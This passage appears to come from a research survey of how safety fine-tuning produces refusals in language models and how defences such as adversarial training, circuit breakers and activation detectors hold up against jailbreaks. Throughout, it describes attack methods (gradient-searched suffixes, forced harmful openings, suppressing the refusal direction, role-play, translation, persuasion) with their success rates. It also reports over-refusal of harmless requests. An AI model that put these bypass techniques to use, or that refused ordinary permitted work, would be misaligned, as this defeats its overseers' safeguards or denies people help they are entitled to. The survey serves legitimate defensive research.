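(W + ΔW)a = Wa + ΔWa

Safety fine-tuning mostly changed how the model processed unsafe inputs. The added part ΔWa was close to zero for safe inputs. It was much larger for unsafe inputs and pointed in directions that the old weights could hardly produce, which is why the clusters separated.

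Next, they attacked the model with artificial versions of the two failures that Wei and colleagues had described. For mismatched generalisation, they replaced task names from the safety training with synonyms that had never appeared in it, much like making a request in a language missing from the safety examples. For competing objectives, they mixed safe and unsafe elements in one input. Against one DPO-trained model, the weakest kind of attack succeeded 31.5% of the time and the strongest 97.2%. The successful inputs produced activations close to those of safe inputs, and ΔW hardly affected them, so the model carried out the task.

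Jain and colleagues analysed only successful attacks, so some of the resemblance to safe inputs may just reflect the model having accepted them. Stronger kinds of attack also looked more like safe inputs than weaker kinds did, which is more telling. The team also found separate clusters in the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, but compared these with models that had only been pre-trained, so the differences could come partly from training to follow instructions.

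### One direction, or several

A *direction* in a model's activations is a pattern of change in which some activations rise and others fall in fixed proportions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared the average activations for harmful and harmless instructions in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they found a single direction that refusal depended on.

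Suppressing this direction made the models answer most of the harmful requests they had previously refused, and their other abilities barely changed. Strengthening it made them refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for instance, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Together, the experiments suggest that the direction is both necessary for refusal and enough to cause it.

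The same researchers' results suggest that written instructions can still keep some models from giving harmful answers after the refusal direction is suppressed. With the direction suppressed and no system prompt, Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of test requests. Its default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines, reduced this to 22.6%. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the figures were 62.9% and 4.4%. The system prompt made little difference to the Qwen models. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, notes that the refusal direction was first demonstrated in English.

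Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, dispute the idea that a single direction controls refusal. They searched for directions by optimisation instead of comparing averages, and found families of directions that control refusal. Each family forms a "cone", which contains every direction made by adding together a few basic directions in non-negative amounts. They found cones with up to five dimensions in every model they tested.

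Directions at right angles to each other may still depend on the same mechanism, because later layers can mix them. So Wollschläger and colleagues also looked for directions that could be suppressed without changing each other's strength anywhere in the model, and found several. In Gemma 2 2B, suppressing more of these directions together removed more refusals, and four of them had a greater effect than the original direction. This is good evidence that refusal has more than one mechanism, although the search used the same target replies throughout and may have missed others. Refusal still looks narrow, since five dimensions are very few in a model such as Qwen 2.5 14B, whose activations have 5,120.

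Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, studied 11 categories of refusal, including refusals of harmful requests, questions with missing information and requests for things the model can't do. Each category had its own direction. Any two directions typically had a similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles.

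Yet strengthening any of these directions made the models refuse more harmful requests and more harmless ones, in much the same proportions whichever direction Joad and colleagues chose. The choice mainly affected the style of the refusal, such as whether the model cited a policy or asked for missing details. Strengthening refusal as a whole therefore seems a poor way to block more harmful requests without also refusing more harmless ones.

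Suppressing the direction for safety refusals nearly eliminated those refusals, but the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of incomplete or impossible requests. A single direction therefore explains safety refusals better than refusals in general. The main tests used only 200 prompts on each of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the pattern may differ in today's largest models.

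### Recognising harm without refusing

A model could represent a request as harmful and still answer it. To look for this, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, read the activations of three small chat models at the last token of the user's message and at the end of the markers that separate the message from the reply. The activations at the last token of the message grouped requests mainly by whether they were harmful, while those at the end of the markers grouped them mainly by whether the model would refuse.

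To check that the harmfulness and refusal directions represented different things, Zhao and colleagues devised a test in which recognising harm and refusing would lead to opposite answers. They gave the model harmless requests, such as how to "kill the lights" in a room, and asked it to reply "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" if it could not. Strengthening the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while strengthening the refusal direction generally left it at "No". If the two directions had represented the same thing, strengthening either one should have had the same effect on the answer.

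This helps to explain over-refusal. When the models wrongly refused harmless requests, their activations at the first point still marked 78.5% to 100% of those requests as harmless, depending on the model. In most of these cases, then, the models had classified the request correctly and the error came later. So the trade-off between missed harms and over-refusal is probably not fixed, and training that ties refusal more closely to recognised harm could reduce both.

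Zhao and colleagues also examined successful jailbreaks. The table gives the share of these in which the model's activations still marked the request as harmful.

| Model | Near-gibberish suffix | Ready-made jailbreak template | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 100% | 41.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 91.0% | 100% | 65.0% |
| Qwen2 7B | 100% | 53.5% | 75.0% |

The suffixes nearly always prevented the refusal without hiding the harm. Persuasion, which rewrites a request with reasons to comply, often made the request register as harmless, and so did the templates on Qwen2. Of the three, persuasion is most like the false pretexts that hide a request's purpose. Some covert prompts seem to work by changing how the model classifies the request, so strengthening the link between recognising harm and refusing would not stop them.

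These findings also cast doubt on one reading of Jain and colleagues' claim that the model processes a successful jailbreak as if it were safe. They took their measurements when the model was about to answer or already answering. According to Zhao and colleagues, the activations by that point mainly reflect whether the model will accept the request. A jailbreak could therefore look safe in those measurements even though the model had registered it as harmful a moment earlier.

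### The first few words of a reply

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply. They call this shallow alignment.

One study found that refusals nearly always begin the same way. On a test set of 330 harmful requests, the chat version of Llama 2 7B opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. When the base model was given the same requests and made to start each reply with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. For the Gemma 7B base model, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. The base models had already learned from ordinary text how a refusal continues, so safety training could get nearly all of its effect by changing how replies begin.

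To see whether it had done so, they compared the two versions of each model at every point in a harmful answer. They obtained harmful answers to the 330 requests from a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo, ran each answer through the base and chat versions one token at a time, and computed the KL divergence between the two versions' predictions for the next token.

Suppose that at the first token the chat version gives a refusing word a probability of 0.9 and a complying word 0.1, while the base version gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The divergence is 1.15. Thirty tokens into the harmful answer, if the chat version gives two possible next words 0.7 and 0.3 and the base version gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is only 0.02. In both the Llama and Gemma models, Qi and colleagues found that the divergence was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards, so once a harmful answer was under way,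 the chat model continued it much as the base model would.

The danger is clear if we split the probability of a harmful reply in two:

P(harmful reply) = P(harmful opening) × P(rest of the reply | harmful opening)

If training cuts the first factor to 0.001 and leaves the second at 0.9, the product is 0.0009, and the model looks very safe in ordinary testing. But if anything makes the reply start harmfully, the probability of the rest is still 0.9. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama 2 7B Chat gave harmful content 42.1% of the time, and with forty tokens it did so 57.0% of the time.

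Shallow alignment explains more precisely why demanding an agreeable opening worked for Wei and colleagues. It also explains why suffixes tuned by an automatic search to produce such an opening work, and it may help explain why later fine-tuning can quickly erode refusals.

Qi and colleagues trace the shallowness to the training methods. People who write example replies don't normally write half of a harmful answer and then refuse, so supervised training contains no such cases. Reinforcement learning rewards the model only for replies it writes itself. Once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so the training has little chance to correct what the model would write after one.

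More recent studies support parts of this account and qualify others. Fu and colleagues compared a small reasoning model, Qwen3-0.6B, with a copy told to answer safely. On 500 harmful examples, the difference between the two peaked within the first ten tokens of the reply and faded after about the thirtieth. The difference also depended on the token itself, and was large for formatting marks and words such as "Sure" and "Here".

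How far into a response safety training suppresses unsafe text depends on the method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard DPO with training in stages by measuring how strongly each suppresses unsafe text. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, the measure averaged 3.3 for standard DPO and 9.0 for staged training. Shallow alignment is therefore a common but avoidable result of safety fine-tuning.

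*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) adds that a model may recognise harm late in a reply without acting on it. Partway through a reply, its experiments reinserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn and measured the activations there. Those activations separated harmful from harmless text more clearly the further the reply had gone. Activations at the reply's ordinary tokens gave a much weaker signal.

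### Whether a small change means weak protection

Safety fine-tuning changes little inside the model, but that alone doesn't explain why refusals are fragile. A small change can work very well as long as nobody interferes with it, and the chat models that Arditi and colleagues studied refused nearly all plain harmful requests. The size of the change also doesn't determine how hard a model is to attack. In the artificial language, all three training methods made small, specialised changes, yet the models trained with DPO and unlearning were harder to attack than the one with supervised training. Enlarging the supervised model's ΔW beyond its trained size also made it more resistant, without making it worse at safe tasks.

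Whether an attacker can reach the change matters more. Someone who has downloaded the weights can interfere with the refusal direction, so a narrow mechanism is weak protection against that attacker. A chat user can only send text, but that can be enough. Arditi and colleagues found that near-gibberish suffixes weakened the refusal direction's signal. Wollschläger and colleagues tuned suffixes to weaken one of their independent directions, and these jailbroke the model 36% of the time. But they needed access to the model's internals to find those suffixes, so the result is weak evidence of how easily an ordinary user could do the same.

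Qi and colleagues tested the effect of shallow alignment more directly by training a model to recover from harmful openings. Supplying such an opening then almost stopped working as an attack, while the success rate of a suffix attack on the same requests only halved, from 36.5% to 18.4%. Shallowness seems to have been the main reason the first attack worked, but only part of the reason the second did. Safety training can still be useful without reaching deep into a reply. Fu and colleagues' method concentrates its corrections on the early tokens, and it improved resistance to jailbreaks while reducing reasoning ability less than the training methods they compared it with.

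Narrowness and shallowness don't fully explain why covert prompts work. If the bakery's assistant classifies a request for a bedtime story about baking as harmless, nothing triggers a refusal at the start of its reply, however many directions could produce one. Deeper training might still help once the story starts listing quantities, because the reply then looks like a recipe even though the request didn't. It would help less against the customer posing as the new pastry chef, because that request looks just like a genuine one.

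## Training the model against attacks

Ordinary refusal training mostly uses plain requests, which is one reason covert prompts get past it. Developers have therefore tried including attacks in the training. Their methods differ mainly in whether they expect an attack to act on the prompt's wording, the model's activations, the opening of the reply, or the model's interpretation of the request. The first published results are often excellent, but the methods often do much worse when retested with new attacks.

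### Adding attacks to the training examples

In *adversarial training*, the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it to refuse anyway. The training minimises:

average of loss( model's reply to attack(x), refusal )

Here x is a harmful request, and attack(x) is the same request after a search has changed it to make a harmful reply likely. Suppose an automatic search finds a string of nonsense that, when added to a request, makes the bakery's assistant reveal the honey cake recipe. The bakery adds the request and its string to the training data, followed by a refusal, and trains the model on this data. It then runs the search again, because the updated model may have a different weak point.

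A well-known example is R2D2, a version of Mistral 7B trained against GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), which swaps tokens in a suffix added to the request until the model is likely to begin its reply by agreeing. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) compared R2D2 with the ordinary Mistral 7B on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests and attacks. GCG succeeded 88.7% of the time against the ordinary model and 7.8% against R2D2. But the success rate of PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request after seeing the replies, fell only from 69.5% to 59.9%.

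The protection extended to some attacks that R2D2 had not been trained on. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Enhancing Model Defense Against Jailbreaks with Proactive Safety Reasoning* that replacing letters with similar-looking digits worked on 45% of requests to the ordinary model and none to R2D2. Role-play, however, still worked on 63% of requests to R2D2, compared with 72% to the ordinary model. This may be because odd spelling resembles the nonsense strings in R2D2's training, while role-play reads like normal text.

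R2D2 is also less useful than the ordinary model. On MT-Bench, which scores the quality of replies out of ten, R2D2 scored 6.00 and the ordinary model 7.60. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Yang and colleagues found that R2D2 scored 38.6% and the ordinary model 49.5%. Adversarial training may not explain the whole gap, because the two models' fine-tuning also differed in other ways.

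### Attacking the activations instead of the text

Searching for attack prompts is slow, and the search finds only attacks of the kind it looks for. *Latent adversarial training* skips the text and changes the model's activations directly. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, divide the model into a part f that turns a prompt x into activations and a part g that turns activations into a reply. Training alternates between two steps:

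attack: choose a change δ, no larger than ε, to minimise loss( g(f(x) + δ), harmful reply )

defence: adjust the weights to minimise loss( g(f(x) + δ), refusal )

Suppose the bakery's assistant refuses whenever one particular activation is above zero, and a plain request for the recipe sets it to 2. If the attack can shift the activation by up to 3, it can lower it to −1 and get the recipe. To resist, the model has to learn to set the activation above 3 for recipe requests. A disguise the bakery never thought of, such as a request in Welsh, will also fail if it lowers the activation by less than 3. If the disguise lowers the activation by more than that, the training doesn't guarantee a refusal.

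Sheshadri and colleagues shifted activations at four layers at once. To preserve the model's other abilities, they penalised changes in its predictions on ordinary conversations. The table gives attack success rates for Llama 3 8B as released, after extra refusal training, and after refusal training combined with latent adversarial training.

| Attack | As released | Refusal training | Combined training |
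|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Forced harmful opening | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| GCG with many example exchanges | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

Extra refusal training alone made the model slightly more vulnerable to PAIR. The combined training did best against all four attacks, but it also included a related method that perturbs the numbers representing the prompt's tokens, so the table can't show how much of the improvement came from latent adversarial training itself.

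The training made the model only slightly less useful. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, and the model still answered 99.8% of a set of harmless requests. On Llama 2, the combined training needed over 700 times fewer passes through the model than R2D2's method. Sheshadri and colleagues still found jailbreaks by hand, although they describe this as relatively difficult.

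### Circuit breakers and their retests

Circuit breakers act on the activations that accompany a harmful answer. Attackers can word a request in many ways, but the idea is that the model has to pass through similar internal states to write the answer. If training makes those states unusable, the disguise shouldn't matter. The method targets shallow alignment in particular, because it can act after a harmful reply has begun.

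Zou and colleagues trained models on harmful answers and on harmless conversations. Slightly simplified, the loss is:

loss = c₁ × max(0, cos(a, a′)) + c₂ × ‖b − b′‖

Here a stands for the original model's activations on a harmful answer and a′ for the trained model's activations on the same text, while b and b′ are the equivalents for harmless text. The cosine is 1 when two activations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If a is (3, 4) and a′ is (4, 3), the cosine is 0.96 and the loss is high. If training moves a′ to (4, −3), the cosine is 0, and the model should no longer write the answer that the old activations would have produced. The second term keeps the model working as before on harmless text. Early in training, c₁ is much larger than the other weight, and by the end the two are equal.

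For models that already refuse harmful requests, Zou and colleagues removed the requests from the training examples and trained on the answers alone. The requests might have triggered an ordinary refusal instead of the internal states the researchers wanted to disrupt.

Training cut Llama 3 8B's average rate of harmful replies across ten test conditions, including plain requests, from 38.1% to 3.8%, and Mistral 7B's from 76.7% to 9.8%. Forcing a harmful opening on Llama 3 worked 84.9% of the time before training and 3.3% afterwards. MT-Bench scores hardly changed, but Llama 3's over-refusal rate on a set of real user conversations rose from 2.2% to 6.2%. Protection also depended on the training examples, as models trained on one category of harm resisted requests from distant categories less well.

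Other researchers soon attacked the released models. One of the original tests had optimised the numbers that represent a prompt's tokens, and it succeeded 9.6% of the time against Llama 3 with circuit breakers and 15.7% against Mistral. This kind of attack requires access to the model's internals and produces inputs that nobody could type. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, modified it and reached 100% on both models. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024) reports 95% success with a single optimised input that worked across many requests, and suggests that this input made the activations look harmless to the circuit breaker.

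Zou and colleagues had called this kind of access unrealistically strong, and the attack also broke the ordinary models most of the time. Their objection is reasonable for a commercial chatbot, but attackers do have this access when a model's weights are published, and in that setting little of the original claim holds up in the retests.

Access to the internals can also help an attacker search for prompts made of ordinary text. *Breaking Circuit Breakers* found the Llama 3 version moderately vulnerable when the search aimed for a response with a different opening from the usual agreeable one, and highly vulnerable when the model's activations guided the search. So the original tests partly measured resistance to one choice of target.

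Some tests with text prompts were more favourable. *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024) trained a program to generate large numbers of gibberish suffixes and used it on a version of Llama 2 7B with circuit breakers. With 200 suffixes for each request, the attack succeeded on 10 of 520 requests in one test set and none of 100 in another. But the program had learned its suffixes from the undefended model, so the test doesn't show how well an attack designed against the circuit breakers would work.

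Yang and colleagues found that the Mistral version resisted some disguises much better than others. Circuit breakers cut the success rate of role-play from 72% to 5%, and of demanding an agreeable opening from 92% to 6%. The rate fell only from 55% to 43% for translating the request into Malayalam, and from 45% to 39% for replacing letters with digits. Circuit breakers therefore seem to help most when the disguise hides the request's purpose and least when it hides the wording. That would make sense if a harmful answer in Malayalam produces activations unlike those of the English training examples.

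Skilled human testers did better still against CYGNET, a defence that Zou and colleagues made by combining circuit breakers with other controls on activations. Li and colleagues' testers broke it on most requests after automated attacks had failed. The two results are compatible because Zou and colleagues had limited their claims to single-turn conversations, but a real attacker has no reason to stop after one turn.

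It is also unclear how much circuit breakers reduce a model's usefulness. *AnchorRep* (2026) found that the public Llama 3 version scored 0.76 points higher on MT-Bench than the model without circuit breakers, which is unusual for safety training. A version retrained from the official recipe scored 0.18 points lower. The public version's higher score may therefore come partly from something that isn't in the recipe.

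Detectors that read activations have had similar trouble. JBShield, which uses activations without training the model, flags a prompt only if one signal marks it as harmful and another marks it as a jailbreak, so an attacker who suppresses either signal avoids detection. The original evaluation reported a success rate of 0% for some attacks on Llama 3 8B. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) designed an attack against the detector itself, and its success rate averaged 46.2%.

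They then built a replacement detector that checks whether activations form a normal pattern across several layers and positions. Their best attack on it succeeded only 7% of the time and needed 13 times as much computation. To jailbreak the model, an attacker has to weaken the refusal signal, which disturbs the pattern that the detector checks. This is a good reason to expect the new detector to resist attacks better. So far, though, the evidence for it comes from its own designers, as the evidence for JBShield once did.

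### Recovering from a bad start

Training on *recovery replies* attacks shallow alignment more directly. The developer takes a harmful request, adds the first few tokens of a harmful answer, and writes a refusal to follow them. For the bakery's assistant, an example might begin with "Beat four eggs with" and continue with "Sorry, I can't share this recipe." The loss counts only the refusal:

loss = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, h₁, …, hₖ, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

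Here h₁ to hₖ are the tokens of the harmful opening and y is the refusal. If the model learns to refuse even after this opening, an attacker who can force the opening gains little.

Training a model to break off harmful answers works mainly against the attacks it is designed for. In Qi and colleagues' experiment, it helped far more against forced openings than against suffix attacks. The model may also learn to break off harmless answers, so the training mix needs to include harmless answers that run to the end.

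A developer who writes the bad openings has to guess what they will look like. *On-policy self-distillation*, which Fu and colleagues adapted to safety training under the name OPSA, avoids this by letting the model write its own replies and correcting them token by token. It uses two copies of the same model. The "teacher" is frozen and has an extra instruction in its prompt, which asks for a safe answer when the request is harmful and a helpful one when it isn't. The "student" sees only the request. The student writes a reply, and training moves its prediction at each token towards the teacher's prediction at the same point:

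loss = Σₜ KL( teacher's prediction at token t ‖ student's prediction at token t )

If the student starts a harmful answer, the teacher can give more probability to a next token that breaks off the answer, so training also corrects the student after its own bad starts. Where the two copies already agree, the loss is near zero and the weights hardly change. Fu and colleagues think this limits the damage to reasoning. Their formula sums over both harmful and harmless requests, and in practice they averaged the KL divergence in both directions.

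The method depends on a good instruction for the teacher. Fu and colleagues wrote 30 candidates and measured each one's *teacher flip rate*, the share of harmful requests where the instruction changes an unsafe answer into a safe one. If the model answers 60 of 100 harmful requests unsafely and an instruction fixes 45 of those answers, the rate is 45%. They tried three instructions on each of three models, with flip rates from 9% to 78%. In every model, a higher rate led to fewer harmful answers after training.

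They then attacked the trained models with HarmBench's 159 harmful behaviours and compared OPSA with ThinkSafe. ThinkSafe also uses an instruction to help the model write its own safe answers, but then trains on them as fixed examples. The table gives the percentage of behaviours for which at least one attempt succeeded. Each cell lists the results for the original model, ThinkSafe and OPSA, in that order.

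| Model | Human-written jailbreaks | Forced opening | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 100 / 99.4 / 96.2 | 72.3 / 11.3 / 3.8 | 62.9 / 39.0 / 45.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 / 100 / 100 | 55.3 / 6.9 / 0 | 52.8 / 31.4 / 25.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 100 / 90.6 / 61.6 | 21.4 / 0.6 / 0 | 39.0 / 13.8 / 15.7 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 100 / 100 / 96.9 | 76.1 / 26.4 / 7.5 | 67.3 / 53.5 / 43.4 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 100 / 98.1 / 98.7 | 37.7 / 15.1 / 1.3 | 57.2 / 26.4 / 32.1 |

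OPSA improved most on forced openings, as expected from training that concentrates on early tokens. Against PAIR, it did worse than ThinkSafe on three of the five models, but better than no safety training on all five.

The strongest result for human-written jailbreaks is on Qwen3-8B, where the share of behaviours broken at least once was 90.60% (144 behaviours) with ThinkSafe and 61.60% (98) with OPSA. The average success rate per attempt was already low with ThinkSafe, at 1.40%, and was 0.70% with OPSA. The two measures differ because Fu and colleagues tried many jailbreaks on each behaviour. For an attacker willing to try the whole collection, 61.60% is the relevant figure, and it is still high.

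On the R1-Distill models, the results for human-written jailbreaks were mixed. The average success rate per attempt was higher with OPSA than with ThinkSafe, at 31.5% against 26.1% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 20.9% against 10.8% for the larger one. But on the smaller model, the jailbreaks elicited slightly fewer of the harmful behaviours at least once with OPSA, so more jailbreaks apparently worked on each of those behaviours.

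OPSA had little effect on reasoning. On a set of mathematics, science and coding tests, the average score fell by 3.7 points for the smallest Qwen model, rose by 2.5 points for Qwen3-8B, and changed by less for the others. Over-refusal is a more serious problem. On one set of harmless prompts, the original models refused at most 0.5%, and after OPSA they refused between 7.6% and 20.8%. ThinkSafe, a rival method, led to even more refusals on four of the five models, but people with harmless requests would still notice the change after OPSA.

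### Reasoning about a policy before answering

Developers can also train a model to reason about a written safety policy before it answers, a method called *deliberative alignment* that OpenAI developed for reasoning models such as o1. Suppose the bakery's policy forbids revealing the recipe in any form. When a user asks for the bedtime story about the baker and her granddaughter, the assistant might reason that the story would contain every quantity, and tell it with the quantities left out.

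Training the model to reason from written rules targets mismatched generalisation, because a rule can apply to wordings that never appeared in training. Forcing the model to open with agreement is also less useful to an attacker if the model has already reasoned that it should refuse. This training can't solve the problem of false pretexts, such as the customer posing as the new pastry chef. Yang and colleagues point to later studies that jailbroke advanced reasoning models despite such efforts.

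Yang and colleagues developed a related method for small models that don't normally reason before answering. They rewrote the training answers so that each one first summarises what the user wants, then checks it against eight categories of harm, and then refuses or helps. They also rewrote the harmful requests using slang, unusual dialects and persuasion, and added harmless questions. When they left out the harmless questions, the model refused everything and its accuracy on ordinary tests fell to zero.

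The full method cut the success rate of role-play attacks on Mistral 7B from 72% to 2%, and of translation into Malayalam from 55% to 0%. GCG still succeeded 38% of the time, a much higher rate than those published for R2D2 and circuit breakers. Accuracy fell by 2.5 points on GSM8K and 2.7 on MMLU. Replies also take longer, because the model has to check harmless requests too.

The reasoning explains only part of the improvement. When Mistral was trained on the same rewritten requests with plain refusals and no reasoning, role-play still succeeded only 1% of the time, but French translation succeeded 12% of the time instead of 1%, and GCG 88% instead of 38%. Adding safety instructions to each message, without any training, had already reduced role-play's success rate to between 8% and 17%.

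Some of the tests also resembled the training. Yang and colleagues used examples from the SORRY-Bench benchmark to guide the slang, dialect and persuasion in their training requests, and tested the model on those disguises with the same benchmark. The translation results are better evidence of how the model handles unfamiliar disguises, because the training requests included no translations.

### Learning vigilance from trick questions

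Before safety training, Wang and colleagues trained their models on harmless trick questions, which they call "cunning data", from a Chinese online forum. They hope that a model trained to detect the trick in a harmless question will also detect the harmful request hidden in a covert prompt.

The training uses the same teacher-and-student arrangement as OPSA. The teacher's prompt includes a note explaining the trap in each question, and the student answers without the note.

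Wang and colleagues tested three models on three sets of disguised or multi-turn attacks and measured how often the replies were unsafe or controversial. Training on the trick questions alone reduced this rate in eight of the nine combinations of model and attack set, by 9.2 percentage points on average. Models trained on the questions and then given safety training had lower rates than models given only safety training in all nine combinations, by an average of 12.0 points.

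On the WildJailbreak test set, the original Qwen3-8B gave unsafe or controversial replies 77% of the time. Safety training on 5,000 examples chosen to counter disguised requests reduced this to 65%. Training only on the trick questions, which barely mentioned safety, reduced it to 47%. Even with both kinds of training, the rate was still 41%.

Wang and colleagues also examined the reasoning that the models wrote before answering. With safety training alone, the models worked out what a disguised prompt was asking for about as often as they did with the trick questions added. But adding the trick questions made a safety rule 14 to 16 points more likely to decide the answer before any harmful planning began. Zhao and colleagues had found something similar inside other models, which could register a request as harmful and still comply. The training seems to have strengthened the link between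 noticing a problem and acting on it, rather than the noticing itself, as the word "vigilance" would suggest.

Training on trick questions before safety training had modest side effects. Average reasoning scores barely changed, although training on the trick questions alone lowered two models' scores on a coding test by 5 to 7 points. On 250 harmless prompts written to sound dangerous, refusals were 0.8 to 2.0 points higher than with safety training alone.

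When Wang and colleagues added the trick questions to a much stronger safety method, the average rate of unsafe or controversial replies fell only from 17.40% to 15.05%, and the rate rose in two of the nine combinations. A developer who already trains heavily for safety would probably see a similar gain. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences could be chance. The experiments also don't separate the effect of the questions from that of the teacher-and-student method. About 1% of the questions concerned safety, and nobody has tested the training without those questions.

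### Narrow protection or costlier attacks

These results may mean that each method protects only against the attacks its developers anticipated. R2D2 stopped GCG but remained vulnerable to PAIR. Circuit breakers resisted role-play far better than prompts in Malayalam, and an attack that had rarely worked against them succeeded every time after a few changes. The success rate of attacks on JBShield rose from 0% to 46.2% once they were designed to target it. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) describes the same pattern in the past decade of research on adversarial attacks, in which later evaluations exposed most of the improvised defences as flawed.

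Another interpretation is that the gains are real because attacks now take more computation or more attempts. The most complete failures of circuit breakers came from attackers who had access to the model's internals, and trying 200 gibberish suffixes per request succeeded on only 10 of 520 requests. Derya and Sunar's replacement detector made an attacker use 13 times as much computation for a 7% success rate. After OPSA, an attacker using human-written jailbreaks on Qwen3-8B succeeds about once in 140 attempts, compared with nearly once in three before training. A service that watches for repeated failures would have plenty of time to notice such an attacker.

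Much of the disagreement is about which attacker to consider. For a model with published weights, the first reading is closer to the truth, because the attacker can study the defence for as long as they like and only has to succeed once. For a chatbot that runs on a company's servers, the second is more convincing, at least for automated attacks that send one message at a time. It is less convincing for skilled people who attack through conversation, such as Li and colleagues' testers. Their successful attacks took more effort than pasting in a known jailbreak, but only minutes on average.

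Training can evidently teach something more general than a list of known attacks, so the first reading, in its strict form, also goes too far. The trick questions weren't written with any jailbreak in mind, yet training on them helped against several kinds. The reasoning method reduced the success of translated requests, though its training had included none. It is unclear how well these gains would hold up against a determined attacker. Wang and colleagues used existing benchmarks, and Fu and colleagues used standard attacks from HarmBench. Even PAIR, which adapts to a model's replies, wasn't designed around OPSA's weaknesses. Circuit breakers looked at least as good at the same stage, before anyone had built an attack specifically for them.

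## Measuring how robust the trained model is

Circuit breakers did well in their first tests but much worse once other researchers had designed attacks against them. A test result therefore depends on the test as well as on the model. To measure robustness, a tester chooses the harmful requests, the attacks and the number of attempts, collects and judges the replies, and reports the attacks' success rate with a margin of error.

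### Choosing the requests

A system card is a developer's report on its safety tests of a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which covers a family of models that includes GPT-5.6 Sol, uses two sets of requests. The first consists of difficult conversations, based on real use, that earlier models had not handled well. OpenAI introduced it because its models were scoring close to full marks on the older tests. The second is a sample of past ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI had Sol rewrite the last reply in each one and used an automatic judge to count violations, which gave an estimate of about 8.6 breaches of the harassment policy per 100,000 replies.

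Neither a set of typical conversations nor a set built from older models' failures is a good measure of resistance to jailbreaks. Few ordinary users attack the model, so the rate of unsafe responses in typical conversations can be low even if the model is easy to break. The set built from older models' failures leaves out requests that those models handled well but the new one might not.

Researchers who study jailbreaks usually start with a fixed list of plainly harmful requests, such as HarmBench, and use attacks to disguise them. They also need harmless requests that sound harmful, because otherwise a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

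### How many attempts the attacker gets

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is:

P(at least one success in k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 18% after ten attempts, 64% after fifty and 87% after a hundred. Two testers could run the same attack on the same model and report success rates of 2% and 87% because one allowed a single attempt per request and the other allowed a hundred.

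Real attempts are not independent, and this can greatly change the result. Suppose the bakery has 100 secret recipes, and a tester tries 100 times to get each one from its assistant. One version of the assistant has a 2% chance of leaking the requested recipe on each attempt. Another version always leaks the same two recipes and never leaks the rest. Both have an attack success rate of 2% per attempt, but the tester gets about 87 recipes from the first and only two from the second.

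Most models fall somewhere between these extremes, because some requests are easier to jailbreak than others. If pᵢ is the chance of success per attempt on request i, and p̄ is the average of these chances, then:

average of [ 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ ] ≤ 1 − (1 − p̄)ᵏ

When requests differ in difficulty, putting the average success rate into the simple formula overestimates how many of them an attacker will eventually break. This assumes that each request's chance of success stays the same from one attempt to the next. If the attacker learns from each refusal, the chances rise, and the formula can underestimate the danger.

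Repeating the same prompt can change the outcome, because a model picks its words partly at random. In *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, Luo and Gowda (2026) collected up to five replies to each prompt and found more harmful behaviour than a single reply revealed. About three replies were enough to find most of it. If every prompt had the same small chance of success, five replies would have found nearly five times as much harmful behaviour as one. The early levelling-off therefore suggests that some prompts were much more likely to work than others. This is weak evidence about current chatbots, because the study used very small models and labelled the replies with simple rules.

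A useful report therefore gives the rate per attempt, the rate per request and the number of attempts allowed.

### A model with only one rule

When a jailbreak works, it is often unclear whether training failed to make the model follow its rules under attack or the rules were too vague to cover the request. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* rules out vague rules as the explanation by using a single, unambiguous rule against the word "purple".

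The researchers had ChatGPT write 3,552 questions that invite the word "purple", such as what colour red and blue make, and kept 285 of them for the final test. Before training, three models with 7 billion parameters each avoided the word in only 10.9% to 15.1% of their answers. Training with DPO raised this to 100%, but adding suffixes found by GCG to the prompts reduced it to 3.5% or less. The researchers tuned each suffix on ten questions to make the reply begin with "Purple".

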